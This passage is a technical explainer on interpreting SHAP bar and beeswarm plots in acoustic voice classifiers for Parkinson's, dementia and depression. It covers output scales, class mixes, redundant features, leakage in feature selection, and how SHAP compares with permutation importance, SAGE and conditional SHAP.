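A ranks first in the bar plot. But if the four recordings would otherwise have a probability of 30%, B raises it to 76%, which changes their label in a classifier with a 50% cut-off. By comparison, a shift of 0.1 raises 30% to 32%, which changes the label only for recordings already next to the cut-off.

Whether B deserves more attention than A depends on what the four are. They might be patients with a rare and severe voice tremor, and then B could be the most interesting feature in the study. They might instead be four recordings of one person, or four faulty files. Squaring the values before averaging, or ranking by the largest value, would put B first, but no single number can show which of these explanations is right.

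### Reading a beeswarm plot

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* introduced the beeswarm plot in 2018 under the name "SHAP summary plot". Each row is a feature and each dot is a recording. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, so a dot to the right of zero means the feature raised the output for that recording. The colour shows the feature's value, usually red for high and blue for low. Dots that would overlap are stacked vertically, so a row is thicker where many recordings have similar SHAP values. The rows are normally in the same order as in the bar plot.

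The dots bring back much of what the average removed:

| Pattern in a row | What it means about the model |
| --- | --- |
| Red dots on the right, blue on the left | Higher values raise the output |
| Red and blue on the right, purple on the left | Both extremes raise the output, as in the pitch example |
| A thick clump at zero and a few distant dots | The feature matters in a few recordings, like feature B |
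| Two separate clumps | The effect changes abruptly at a threshold, as at a split in a tree |
| Dots of one colour spread widely | The effect of the same value depends on other features |

The last pattern, an interaction, is the hardest to read. If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, two recordings with the same HNR get the same interventional SHAP value for HNR. But in the invented jitter and HNR tree from the previous section, a low HNR has a SHAP value of 0.13 when jitter is high and 0.02 when jitter is low, because the tree uses HNR only when jitter is high. These values appear in the beeswarm as two groups of blue dots, but the row doesn't show that jitter is the cause. A dependence plot, which is a scatter plot of one feature's SHAP values against its own values, can reveal the cause when researchers colour the dots by a second feature, in this case jitter.

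The colours show how the model responds, and they can contradict the clinical data, as the shimmer result of Xu and colleagues did. The beeswarm plot also doesn't connect a recording's dots across rows, so it can't explain one patient's prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends a waterfall plot for that, which lists one recording's SHAP values step by step, and warns that a beeswarm can hide small but clinically important groups under the majority. In the Oxford data, a striking cluster of six dots may be one speaker's six recordings.

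### The scale of the output

The SHAP library's default units depend on the type of model, so two bar plots in the same paper may be on different scales, one in probability and the other in log-odds.

Switching between log-odds and probability can change the order and signs of SHAP values as well as the axis labels. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million cases from a logistic regression with two independent features, one with twice the effect of the other. The two versions ranked different features first in 3.5% of individual predictions and gave a SHAP value opposite signs in 6.5%. When the average prediction was further from 50%, these figures rose to 5.5% and 10.7%.

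The sign can change because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose the average log-odds is above zero, as in a dataset made up mostly of patients. For a voice with exactly average jitter, jitter's share is zero in log-odds but positive on the probability scale, because uncertainty about jitter pulls the expected probability towards 50% and learning the value removes that pull.

The overall ranking was more stable. When one feature had five times the other's mean absolute SHAP value in log-odds, it had 6.4 times the other's in probability, and the order never changed. The order can change when features act on different recordings. In a simplified case, HNR adds 2 to the log-odds of recordings that start at 3, and jitter adds 1 to the same number of recordings that start at 0. HNR has the longer bar in log-odds, but jitter has the longer bar in probability, because HNR raises its recordings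 from 95% to 99% and jitter raises its recordings from 50% to 73%.

Kumar and Chandran advise explaining the output that people will act on. For a clinic that uses only a yes-or-no referral, that output would be the decision itself, which gives a third set of SHAP values.

### Which recordings go into the average

An overfitted forest produces outputs close to 0 or 1 for its training recordings and less extreme outputs for new ones. Bars computed on training data therefore tend to be longer, especially for features the forest used to memorise individual recordings. Test recordings better show how the model treats new people, but the test set of a small dataset like Oxford's has very few speakers to plot.

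Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) present *CLE-SH*, a Python package that adds statistical tests to SHAP plots. They split the data into five parts, train five models, and explain each recording with the model that wasn't trained on it. Every recording then appears in the plot, but the plot combines explanations from five models.

The ranking also depends on the mix of patients and healthy speakers. Suppose shimmer moves the output by 0.30 for healthy speakers and 0.05 for patients, while pitch moves it by 0.12 for everyone. With three patients to every healthy speaker, as in the Oxford data, shimmer's mean is 0.11 and pitch ranks first. With the same model but equal numbers of each group, shimmer's mean is 0.175 and shimmer ranks first. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) argues for equal class sizes in both the background and the explained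 data. Equal classes give both groups the same weight, which suits some questions but doesn't represent a clinic where most callers are healthy.

### One ranking per class: the dementia study

With two classes, the SHAP values for "healthy" are the values for "Parkinson's" with the sign reversed, so both classes have the same feature ranking. A classifier with three or more classes has a separate ranking for each class.

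In *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (October 2026), Tran, Restar and Kindo trained models to classify speakers as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment (MCI), or Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The recordings were of people describing the Cookie Theft picture, a standard drawing of a kitchen scene. The best model using summary acoustic features was XGBoost, with a log loss of 0.83. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct class, so lower is better. Guessing one-third for every class scores 1.10, while 0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of about 44% for the correct class.

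That is better than uniform guessing, but it may not be better than always predicting the class proportions. If 70% of the recordings belonged to one class, 20% to another and 10% to the third, always predicting those percentages would score 0.80. Tran and colleagues give no class sizes, so a reader can't tell how much the model had learned. Their best model overall scored 0.66, but it combined a speech model with a language model applied to transcripts, and the SHAP plots don't describe it.

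In the pooled bar plot, variability of the sound level ranks first and age second, though the caption calls all twenty bars "acoustic features". In the plot for dementia alone, age ranks first, so the top feature for dementia in a study of acoustic biomarkers is not a property of the voice. Dementia becomes more common with age, so it makes sense that the model uses age, but age may also be a confounder. For normal cognition, age counts for less, and slope and loudness-peak features dominate.

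Pooling hides these differences. The following invented numbers reproduce the pattern:

| Feature | Normal | MCI | Dementia | Pooled (sum) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound-level variability | 0.20 | **0.25** | 0.25 | **0.70** |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.15 | **0.40** | 0.65 |
| Slope, 0–500 Hz | **0.28** | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Three classes have three different winners, and the pooled winner comes first in only one of them.

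Even the per-class rankings need care, because XGBoost computes a raw score for each class and converts the three scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. A model in which old age raises the dementia score by 0.6 gives the same probabilities as one in which it lowers both other scores by 0.6, but age would have a long bar for dementia in the first model and no bar there in the second. XGBoost's training tends to keep the scores balanced, so such extremes are unlikely, but the split between classes is still partly arbitrary. SHAP values on the probability scale don't have this problem, but Tran and colleagues don't state which scale they used.

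Feature names can also be misleading. The study describes two of its top features as slopes of voiced and unvoiced fundamental frequency between 0 and 500 Hz, and concludes that "pitch dynamics" matter. But unvoiced sound has no fundamental frequency. The features are probably the eGeMAPS measures of how steeply the spectrum rises or falls over that range, which don't measure pitch.

### Single features or families

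Tran and colleagues also conclude that loudness variability, pitch dynamics, spectral shape and timing matter more than any single measure of speech rate. That compares families of features with one feature, and larger families have an advantage. If all 22 Oxford columns had bars of 0.01, shimmer's six columns would add up to 0.06 and the two noise columns to 0.02, so shimmer would look three times as important as noise only because the dataset lists more versions of it.

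The SHAP values of a feature family can also be combined in different ways. Suppose that for one recording the SHAP value is +0.05 for RAP and −0.04 for DDP. Adding the absolute values gives 0.09. Adding the signed values and then taking the absolute value gives 0.01, the size of the family's net contribution to that prediction. Summing the bars in a bar plot always uses the first method, so it can make a family look important even when its members' values largely cancel. Treating the family as a single feature when computing the Shapley values generally gives yet another number.

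A related problem arises when the plotted features aren't the classifier's inputs. Seok, Shin and Bae (2025), in *Exploring Acoustic Correlates of Depression and Preliminary Screening Models*, extracted 6,553 features from the speech of 52 people, 23 of them with major depression. They used principal component analysis to compress the features into a smaller set of weighted mixtures, then trained XGBoost on the mixtures. Their beeswarm, however, has rows for individual MFCC features. This is possible if the SHAP calculation treats the compression and the classifier as one model, or if the results are translated back afterwards, but the paper doesn't explain which was done. The model had an AUC of 0.60 and classified 9 of 16 test speakers correctly, so a plot describing it offers little support for the paper's view that the classifier relies on plausible vocal cues.

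### How people read these plots

Biomedical papers often use these plots. Kim, Lee and Seo searched PubMed for papers on SHAP and machine learning from the first week of April 2024 and were able to access 33. Of these, 84.8% had a summary plot and 81.8% had no dependence plot. Most papers that showed only some of their features stopped at a round number such as 10, 15 or 20 without giving a reason.

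*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, is the most detailed test of how readers interpret such plots. The researchers first watched 11 data scientists work with a model that predicted income, having planted problems in the data, such as the same information about education in two columns. Participants used either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), whose output is a sum of separate curves that people can plot directly. On average, they noticed 2.5 of six issues but rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

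The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and asked what the axes meant. For the plots that summarise the whole model, 1.9% described the score axis accurately, 1.9% were partly right, about 48% only repeated its label, and 48% didn't understand it. Those who misunderstood it often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. These percentages combine SHAP and GAM users, but in a separate comparison the SHAP users read their plots less accurately than the GAM users.

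Some participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared at the top. They trusted the model less, but they were no less confident that the explanation was reasonable, and they rated the model as equally ready for use. Kaur (2024) cites several later studies in which practitioners and lay users also misused or over-trusted such tools.

Studies with clinicians mostly measure whether they like the plots. In a pilot described in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten doctors reviewed three patient cases and rated global SHAP plots 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and usefulness. One doctor praised the plot for highlighting "the most important risk drivers", which is a misreading, since SHAP ranks what drives the model's output rather than the patient's risk. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of a language-based clinical model,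 clinicians rated charts of symptoms with a written summary above standard SHAP bar plots of individual words.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart-care professionals about three kinds of explanation for one patient's predicted risk. Twelve ranked the SHAP bar chart first. But seven were confused at some point about what its values meant, even though the interviewers had briefly introduced it, and several needed help with the axis labels and units. Clinicians can therefore prefer a chart without fully understanding it. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which clinicians' comprehension often differed from their own assessment of it.

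Training may help, but there is little evidence for this. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a prostate cancer study, clinicians watched a video about SHAP bar plots and took a ten-question test before they started. Some questions ask for the patient's age or treatment, which a person can read off the chart without knowing what a SHAP value is. None of these studies tested whether doctors can correctly read a beeswarm plot of acoustic features, whose names are much less familiar than "age" or "blood pressure".

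### What the caption must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. It covers the model and its output, the definition and grouping of features, the reference data, the value function, random seeds and known failure modes, among other things. For a bar plot or beeswarm of voice features, the caption should give at least:

- the model, and its performance on the recordings in the plot
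- the output and its scale, including which class the values refer to, or how the researchers combined the classes
- the number of recordings and speakers in each diagnostic group, and whether they come from training or test data
- the SHAP version (interventional, conditional or path-dependent) and the background data
- what each row is (a single feature, a family or a component), how many rows the plot leaves out, and which rows don't come from the voice

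All of this fits into a few lines. For an invented Parkinson's study it could read:

The bar plot shows the mean absolute SHAP value, in log-odds of Parkinson's disease, for each of the 22 acoustic features in an XGBoost classifier. The averages cover 60 test recordings from 10 speakers (7 patients and 3 healthy) who were not in the training data. The SHAP values come from interventional TreeSHAP, with all 135 training recordings as the background. The classifier's test AUC was 0.81.

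Tran and colleagues' caption for their pooled plot identifies the model, the averaging measure and the three classes, but not the output scale, the background data or the number of recordings. Readers have to look at the bars to see that one of the "acoustic features" is the speaker's age.

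## Does a high rank mean that a feature is useful, and a low rank that it can be dropped?

A feature is useful to a classifier if the classifier makes fewer mistakes with it than without it. The mean absolute SHAP value instead measures how far the feature moves the output. Features with high values are often useful, because training mostly gives weight to features that help on the training data. But the SHAP formula doesn't use the speaker's diagnosis, so a push toward the correct diagnosis counts the same as a push away from it. If someone swapped every diagnosis in a test set, a classifier's accuracy might fall from 90% to 10%, but every bar in the SHAP plot would stay the same length.

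### Bars from a model that has learned nothing

A recording's SHAP values add up to the gap between the model's output for that recording and its average output, so the bars in a plot total at least the average size of that gap. If a model gives half of the recordings 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the bars total at least 0.45, no matter how many of those outputs are wrong.

A feature can rank high without being useful, especially in an overfitted model. Suppose a researcher randomly labels half of a set of recordings "patient" and half "healthy", then trains a random forest on them. Each recording is in the training sample of about 63% of the trees. Those trees, if fully grown, reproduce its label, and the other 37% are right only about half the time. The forest's predicted probability of "patient" is therefore about 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.82 for a recording labelled "patient" and about 0.18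 for one labelled "healthy". The bars in a SHAP plot of this training data total at least 0.32, although the labels are unrelated to the features. On new speakers the bars would be shorter, but not zero, because the trees still split on the features.

Small clinical samples make this kind of memorising easy. Readers can't see it in the plot, so they need to know how well the model performs on new speakers before they interpret the ranking. Seok and colleagues' depression model did little better than chance and still produced a complete beeswarm plot.

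*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned the random-label idea into a test of methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's prediction. The researchers trained one model on the true labels and another on shuffled labels, then compared the explanations for the same images. The second model did no better than guessing on test images, yet some methods' explanations of it still traced the shape of the digit, and an analyst could have mistaken them for explanations of a model trained on the true labels.

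A voice study can run the same check on its ranking:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses between speakers, keeping all of a person's recordings under one label.
2. Retrain the classifier and compute the bar plot exactly as before.
3. Repeat this, say, 100 times and compare the real bars with the shuffled ones.

If jitter's bar is not longer for the real data than for shuffled data, its length is no evidence of a link with the disease. Models trained on the shuffled data should also have an AUC of about 0.5. A much higher AUC means that information is leaking from the training data into the test data.

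### Measures that use the diagnosis

Several other measures of importance compare the model's outputs with the true diagnoses. They differ in how they take a feature away.

**Permutation importance** is the rise in a trained model's error, without retraining, when one column of the data is shuffled so that each recording gets another recording's jitter, for example. The rise is usually averaged over several shuffles. According to *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, researchers can do this on training or held-out data, and held-out data show which features help the model generalise. *Standard audiogram classification from loudness scaling data* (2025), a study of hearing tests, ranks features both by SHAP, in a beeswarm plot, and by permutation importance, with each feature shuffled ten times on the training set and on the test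 set.

**Retraining without the feature** means deleting its column, training a new model on the rest and comparing the two models' errors on held-out data. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. It takes one more training run per feature, and with small samples the difference in error may be mostly noise.

**SAGE** (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee published in 2020, uses Shapley's rule with a different payoff. Instead of the output for one recording, it divides up the reduction in error over a whole dataset:

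$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\phi_0, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X), Y)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the true diagnosis, $\ell$ is the error measure, $\phi_0$ is the average prediction and $f_S(X)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. A feature that makes predictions worse gets a negative share.

| Measure | Uses diagnoses? | Trains new models? | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
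| Mean absolute SHAP value | No | No | How far does this feature move the model's output? |
| Permutation importance | Yes | No | How much worse does this model do with scrambled values of the feature? |
| Retraining without the feature | Yes | Yes | Would a model built without the feature do worse? |
| SAGE | Yes | No | What share of this model's error reduction comes from the feature? |

In the following invented example, the rankings disagree. Pitch, jitter and HNR are independent, and each is "high" in half of new recordings. The model starts from a probability of 0.50 and moves it up or down by a fixed amount for each feature. By chance, the patients in its small training sample had higher voices, so the model relies heavily on pitch, which has no relation to the illness in new speakers. It also underrates the other two features. The error measure is the Brier score, the average squared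 difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a patient, 0 for a healthy speaker). The last two columns show how much the error rises:

| Feature | Shift in the model | True shift | Mean absolute SHAP value | Rise when shuffled | Rise when removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | ±0.20 | 0 | **0.20** | 0 | −0.040 |
| Jitter | ±0.15 | ±0.20 | 0.15 | **0.060** | **0.0375** |
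| HNR | ±0.05 | ±0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.0075 |

With a model shift $a$ and a true shift $t$, error rises by $2at$ when a feature is shuffled and by $2at - a^2$ when it is removed. Pitch ranks first by SHAP but last by both error measures. The complete model has an error of 0.245, barely below the 0.25 of a model that always outputs 0.50. Removing pitch would lower the error to 0.205, a larger improvement than removing any other feature in the table would give.

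Shuffling pitch doesn't reduce the classifier's performance, because it replaces one set of irrelevant values with another. Permutation importance therefore shows that pitch is useless but not that it is harmful, which we can see by removing it.

The removal column applies to both SAGE and retraining, assuming that retraining does not change the other two shifts. The two measures differ when features depend on each other. If two features help only in combination, removing either one and retraining loses the whole benefit, while SAGE credits each with half of it. When two features hold the same information, retraining without one of them does not reduce performance.

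Ranking features by SHAP value can give a different order from ranking them by how much the model's error grows without them, even if the model's probabilities are all correct. Suppose a voice tremor occurs in one recording in ten and raises the probability of illness by 0.40, while shimmer, high in half of the recordings, shifts it by ±0.08. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.080 for shimmer and 0.072 for tremor, so shimmer ranks first. But leaving out tremor raises the Brier score by 0.0144, while leaving out shimmer raises it by only 0.0064, because squared error gives more weight to a few large corrections than to many small ones.

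The KDnuggets blog post *Your Features Are Important?* makes the same distinction between a feature's contribution to predictions and its contribution to error. As a shortcut, it suggests subtracting a feature's SHAP values from the predictions and checking whether the error rises. In the pitch example, this gives the exact values in the removal column without retraining.

All of these measures have problems. Permutation importance creates the same kind of impossible recordings as interventional SHAP. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021) found that this can greatly exaggerate the importance of correlated features, and recommends more direct measures of how performance changes once a feature has no effect. The choice of data also matters. Jo and Kim's *Rethinking Variable Importance in Machine Learning*, a finance study of which company characteristics help to build portfolios,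 found that importance measured on the training sample overfits and gives little reliable guidance.

### When a bar of zero hides a feature the model needs

Researchers who want to shorten a list of features usually look at the bottom of the bar plot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a counterexample showing that even a feature with a mean absolute SHAP value of exactly zero may not be safe to drop. In it, the real values of two features all lie on a ring. The output varies with both features around the ring, but the interventional SHAP value of one of them is zero at every point on it.

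The invented model below shows how this happens. Its 100 recordings fall into four cells of a three-by-three grid, 25 in each. Brackets mark combinations of feature values that no recording has but that the software still uses when it fills in unknown features.

| | Low HNR | Medium HNR | High HNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Low jitter** | (0.95) | 0.35 | (0.95) |
| **Medium jitter** | 0.50 | (0.50) | 0.50 |
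| **High jitter** | (0.05) | 0.65 | (0.05) |

Among real recordings, the output depends only on jitter. It is 0.35 when jitter is low, 0.50 when jitter is medium and 0.65 when jitter is high. For example, a recording with high jitter and medium HNR has an output of 0.65, compared with an average of 0.50.

- If jitter comes first, the software fills in HNR from the background data, where a quarter of recordings have low HNR, half have medium and a quarter have high. The output is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.35, so jitter adds −0.15.
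- If HNR comes first, the output is 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.50. Jitter then raises it to 0.65, adding +0.15.

The average is zero. Jitter's SHAP value is also zero in the other three cells, so its bar has no length, while HNR's bar has a length of 0.075. A researcher who dropped jitter on this evidence would be left with HNR, which can't separate the recordings at 0.35 from those at 0.65.

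The bracketed values make the cancellation possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found such functions with a linear program, an optimisation method for linear constraints. This works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. The program requires the feature's SHAP values to be zero on the real data, then looks for the function whose output changes most with that feature. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce this cancellation, and the researchers don't estimate how often trained models come close to it. In their survey of published uses, they found that scientists mostly interpret the top features and are cautious about discarding the rest.

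The paper's main theorem covers every combination of values that the features take separately, including combinations that never occur together. The model's output is independent of a feature across all these combinations if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every one of them. In the grid, jitter fails this test because its SHAP value is +0.30 or −0.30 in the four corner cells.

This leads to a simple remedy:

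1. Shuffle every column of the data separately, so that each row mixes values from many recordings.
2. Run SHAP on the shuffled table, using it both as the background and as the data to explain.
3. Average the absolute values as usual.

In the grid, the corner cells make up a quarter of the shuffled rows, so jitter's bar becomes 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, the same as HNR's.

A second theorem covers bars that are short but not zero. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and the bar on shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function $g$ that doesn't use the feature stays close to the model $f$:

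$$\text{average of } (f-g)^2 < d^2\varepsilon$$

The bound is loose for a typical voice study. With the 22 Oxford columns, $d^2$ is 484. A constant output of 0.5 has an average squared difference of at most 0.25 from any model whose output lies between 0 and 1, so the theorem is useful only if the bar is shorter than 0.25/484, or about 0.0005. The average also includes the shuffled rows, and when features are strongly correlated, very few of those rows resemble a real voice.

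A third theorem extends the result to KernelSHAP, with an added error term, and holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly. The proof relies on KernelSHAP's output being linear in the payoffs. By default, the Python library selects ten features per recording, which breaks that linearity, so a researcher who wants the guarantee has to turn the selection off. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features, but they offer the remedy to people who use it for this anyway.

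### Irrelevant features with large SHAP values

The opposite error is to give a large SHAP value to a feature that plays no part in a prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define such features logically. A set of features guarantees a prediction if holding them at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

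One of their small classifiers has three yes-or-no features and, in voice terms, could judge men by jitter and women by HNR. It would classify a man with low jitter and low HNR as healthy. His sex and jitter guarantee that result, so his HNR is irrelevant. If all eight combinations of feature values are equally likely, the SHAP values are −0.375 for jitter, −0.25 for sex and +0.125 for HNR. HNR gets a nonzero value because Shapley's rule also averages over cases where the man's sex is unknown, and in those cases his low HNR raises the expected output.

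In that case the irrelevant feature at least ranks last. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives cases in which an irrelevant feature ranks first. One classifier has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 only when the fourth is present together with exactly two of the other three. When all four are present, the output is 0. The first three features guarantee this, so changing the fourth has no effect, but its SHAP value is +0.172, while the three relevant features get −0.120 each. The paper proves that such functions exist for any number of features above a small minimum.

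*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that relevance and attribution are simply different measures. It argues that a feature can be decisive for a prediction and have a Shapley value of zero, and that such a number would mislead people however it was interpreted. Other researchers accepted that there was a problem and looked for substitutes. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) lists several, including power indices, which political scientists use to measure a voter's influence. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) argues for keeping Shapley's rule and changing the definition of the scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still criticises the present definition, calling the use of Shapley values in this field a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

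The objection is partly right. SHAP averages a feature's effect over cases where only some features are known, while the logical definition concerns which features settle the outcome once all of them are known, so the two can disagree without either calculation being wrong. But a clinician reading one patient's SHAP chart probably wants to know what settled the outcome, and the examples show that the chart could mislead them about that.

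These examples are a weaker objection to a bar plot, which averages over many recordings. In the four-feature classifier, the output is never 1 without the fourth feature, so a high overall rank for that feature would be reasonable. The examples also treat every combination of values as equally likely, so the theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues applies directly. A feature can have a SHAP value of zero for one recording and still be decisive there, but if its SHAP value is zero for every combination, the model doesn't use it.

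### SHAP as a feature selector in voice studies

A more direct test of a ranking is to train models on its top features and measure how well they do. *Detecting Parkinson's Disease From an Online Speech-task* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2020) did this with 726 participants, 262 of whom had Parkinson's. The study recorded them saying sentences that begin "The quick brown fox", mostly at home through a webcam and microphone. An XGBoost model trained on acoustic features reached an AUC of 0.75 and an accuracy of 74%, compared with 64% for always answering "no Parkinson's".

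The researchers ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, trained a model on the top feature alone (the variation of one MFCC), then added the other features one at a time in rank order, retraining after each. The AUC levelled off after the eighth feature, pitch period entropy. The journal version, *Detecting Parkinson Disease Using a Web-Based Speech Task* (2021), concludes that SHAP picks out the features that drive the model's performance.

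The test shows that the top eight features are enough, in this dataset, to match the performance of the longer list, which supports the ranking better than a bar plot alone could. It doesn't show that SHAP found the best eight, because it didn't compare the SHAP order with any other. Voice features overlap, so eight features chosen by permutation importance, or even at random, might also have reached a plateau. The lower-ranked features may also carry information about Parkinson's, but only repeat what the first eight already supply.

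The researchers tested each model by leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on everyone except one person, predicts that person's diagnosis and repeats this for all 726. But the SHAP ranking pooled values from the entire dataset, and neither version of the paper describes redoing it for each person left out. Each test person's data therefore influenced the ranking, though with 726 people and at most 52 candidate features, the effect is probably minor.

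The overestimate of accuracy can be very large in smaller studies with more features. For example, a study might have 16 people, half of them patients, and use the 6,373 features of the ComParE set. If every feature were pure noise, a coin flip for each person, the chance that a given feature agrees with the diagnosis, or with its opposite, in at least 13 of the 16 people would be about 2%. On average, about 136 features would do so. A researcher who picks one of them using all 16 people, then tests it on some of the same people, will typically find an accuracy of 81% or more. On new people it would be right half the time. Cross-validation after the selection doesn't fix this, because the feature was chosen using the people in every fold.

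In *Diagnosis of Parkinson's Disease Based on Voice Signals*, Ghaheri, Nasiri and colleagues (2022) used recordings from 80 people. They computed each feature's correlation with the diagnosis over the whole dataset and kept the 32 features above a threshold of 0.47. They then ran 4-fold cross-validation, which gave an accuracy of 85.4%. The bias from selecting features on the whole dataset may be modest, since the filter kept most of them. The filter also affects how to read their SHAP ranking, which they computed last. They note that the ranking agrees well with the correlations, but the filter had already removed RPDE, DFA and absolute jitter, so SHAP could not rank them.

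Rashidi and colleagues avoided this mistake by running the SHAP selection only on the training part of each of five random splits. But they split by recording, so other recordings of the people in the test data almost certainly influenced the selection. They also credit SHAP selection for k-nearest neighbours (a method that classifies a recording by the most similar training recordings) doing much better than in their earlier work. That work used a different dataset, and the results table has no models trained on all the features, so the gain could have come from the change of dataset instead.

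To test whether low-ranked features can be dropped, a study has to repeat the whole selection in every fold. It sets some speakers aside and uses only the others to train the model, rank the features and decide how many to keep. It then trains one model on the kept features and one on all of them, and compares the two on the speakers it set aside. The number of features has to be chosen without those speakers too, because picking the point where test performance levels off as features are added is selecting on the test data.

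## What happens to the ranking when several features measure the same thing?

Retraining a classifier without one feature often doesn't reduce its performance, because another column holds the same information. Voice datasets contain many redundant columns, and SHAP divides the credit among them. The division depends on the version of SHAP and on which of several near-identical columns the classifier happened to use.

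### How strongly voice features overlap

Rahmatallah, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks Identify Parkinson's Disease from Spectrogram Images*, extracted 23 common measurements of a held "aaah" from two collections of recordings, one made over telephone lines (81 people) and the other on smartphones (398 people). Five of the measurements were versions of jitter and six were versions of shimmer, with correlations of about 0.95, which means that one measurement accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other. When the researchers kept just one jitter and one shimmer measure, neither of their two classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, improved.

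The extra columns weren't hurting the predictions, so a researcher who looks only at accuracy has no reason to remove them, but they do cause problems in the explanation.

For the Oxford data, Das and colleagues used the correlation matrix to identify three pairs of near-duplicates: relative and absolute jitter, shimmer and its decibel version, and the 11-point APQ and DDA. RAP and DDP could be added, since they correlate perfectly by definition. In their second Parkinson's dataset, which has 240 recordings from 80 people, the MFCCs and their rates of change correlated with one another mostly at 0.7 to 0.9. Five versions of HNR, each for a different frequency band, also correlated with one another. Jitter and shimmer had only low to moderate correlations with those two groups. If the MFCCs of Rashidi and colleagues overlap as much, MFCC_11_mean's rank above MFCC_10_mean may mean very little.

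### Two near-copies, one of them unused

Suppose a dataset has two features, jitter and RAP, that are standardised (average 0, standard deviation 1), normally distributed and correlated at 0.95. The model outputs the value of jitter, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The recording being explained has a value of 1 on both features. Its output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the two SHAP values must add up to 1.

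| Known features | Interventional payoff | Conditional payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.95 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Interventional and conditional SHAP differ only when the second feature is known and the first is not. Interventional SHAP then uses the first feature's overall average, which is 0, while conditional SHAP uses its average among recordings with the same value on the second feature. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give the formula for this conditional average when features are normally distributed. For two standardised features, it is the known value multiplied by the correlation, here 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

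With two features there are two orders of arrival, and each SHAP value is the average of two steps. The interventional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = 1 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0$$

and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.95) = 0.525 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.475$$

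The model does not use the second feature, yet conditional SHAP gives it almost half the credit. For any recording, the second feature's conditional SHAP value is $0.475\,x_2$. Averaged over many recordings, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.80 for the first feature and 0 for the second with interventional SHAP, and 0.45 and 0.38 with conditional SHAP.

### True to the model or true to the data?

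Janzing and colleagues regard the 0.475 as a mistake, because changing the second input would not change the output. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a similar example and also calls the conditional values misleading, especially when features are highly correlated. Aas and colleagues instead define the payoff as the expected output given the known feature values, so in their view a method that ignores the correlation gets the payoff wrong, even for a linear model.

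Experiments by supporters of interventional and conditional SHAP can't show which values are right, because each side measured error against the values it already favored. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average. Interventional SHAP came much closer to this quantity than conditional SHAP did, but the quantity is itself the interventional SHAP value of a linear model. Aas and colleagues compared several methods with the exact conditional values on simulated data. With ten skewed, heavy-tailed features, the average error was 1.18 for ordinary KernelSHAP and 0.20 for their best conditional method.

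Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP values depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then simulated each applicant improving by setting features to their average values, in order of SHAP value. The interventional order lowered the predicted risk much faster. This was nearly inevitable, because moving a feature to its average changes a linear score by exactly its interventional SHAP value. Still, the example shows that interventional values suit someone who wants to know what would change the model's decision.

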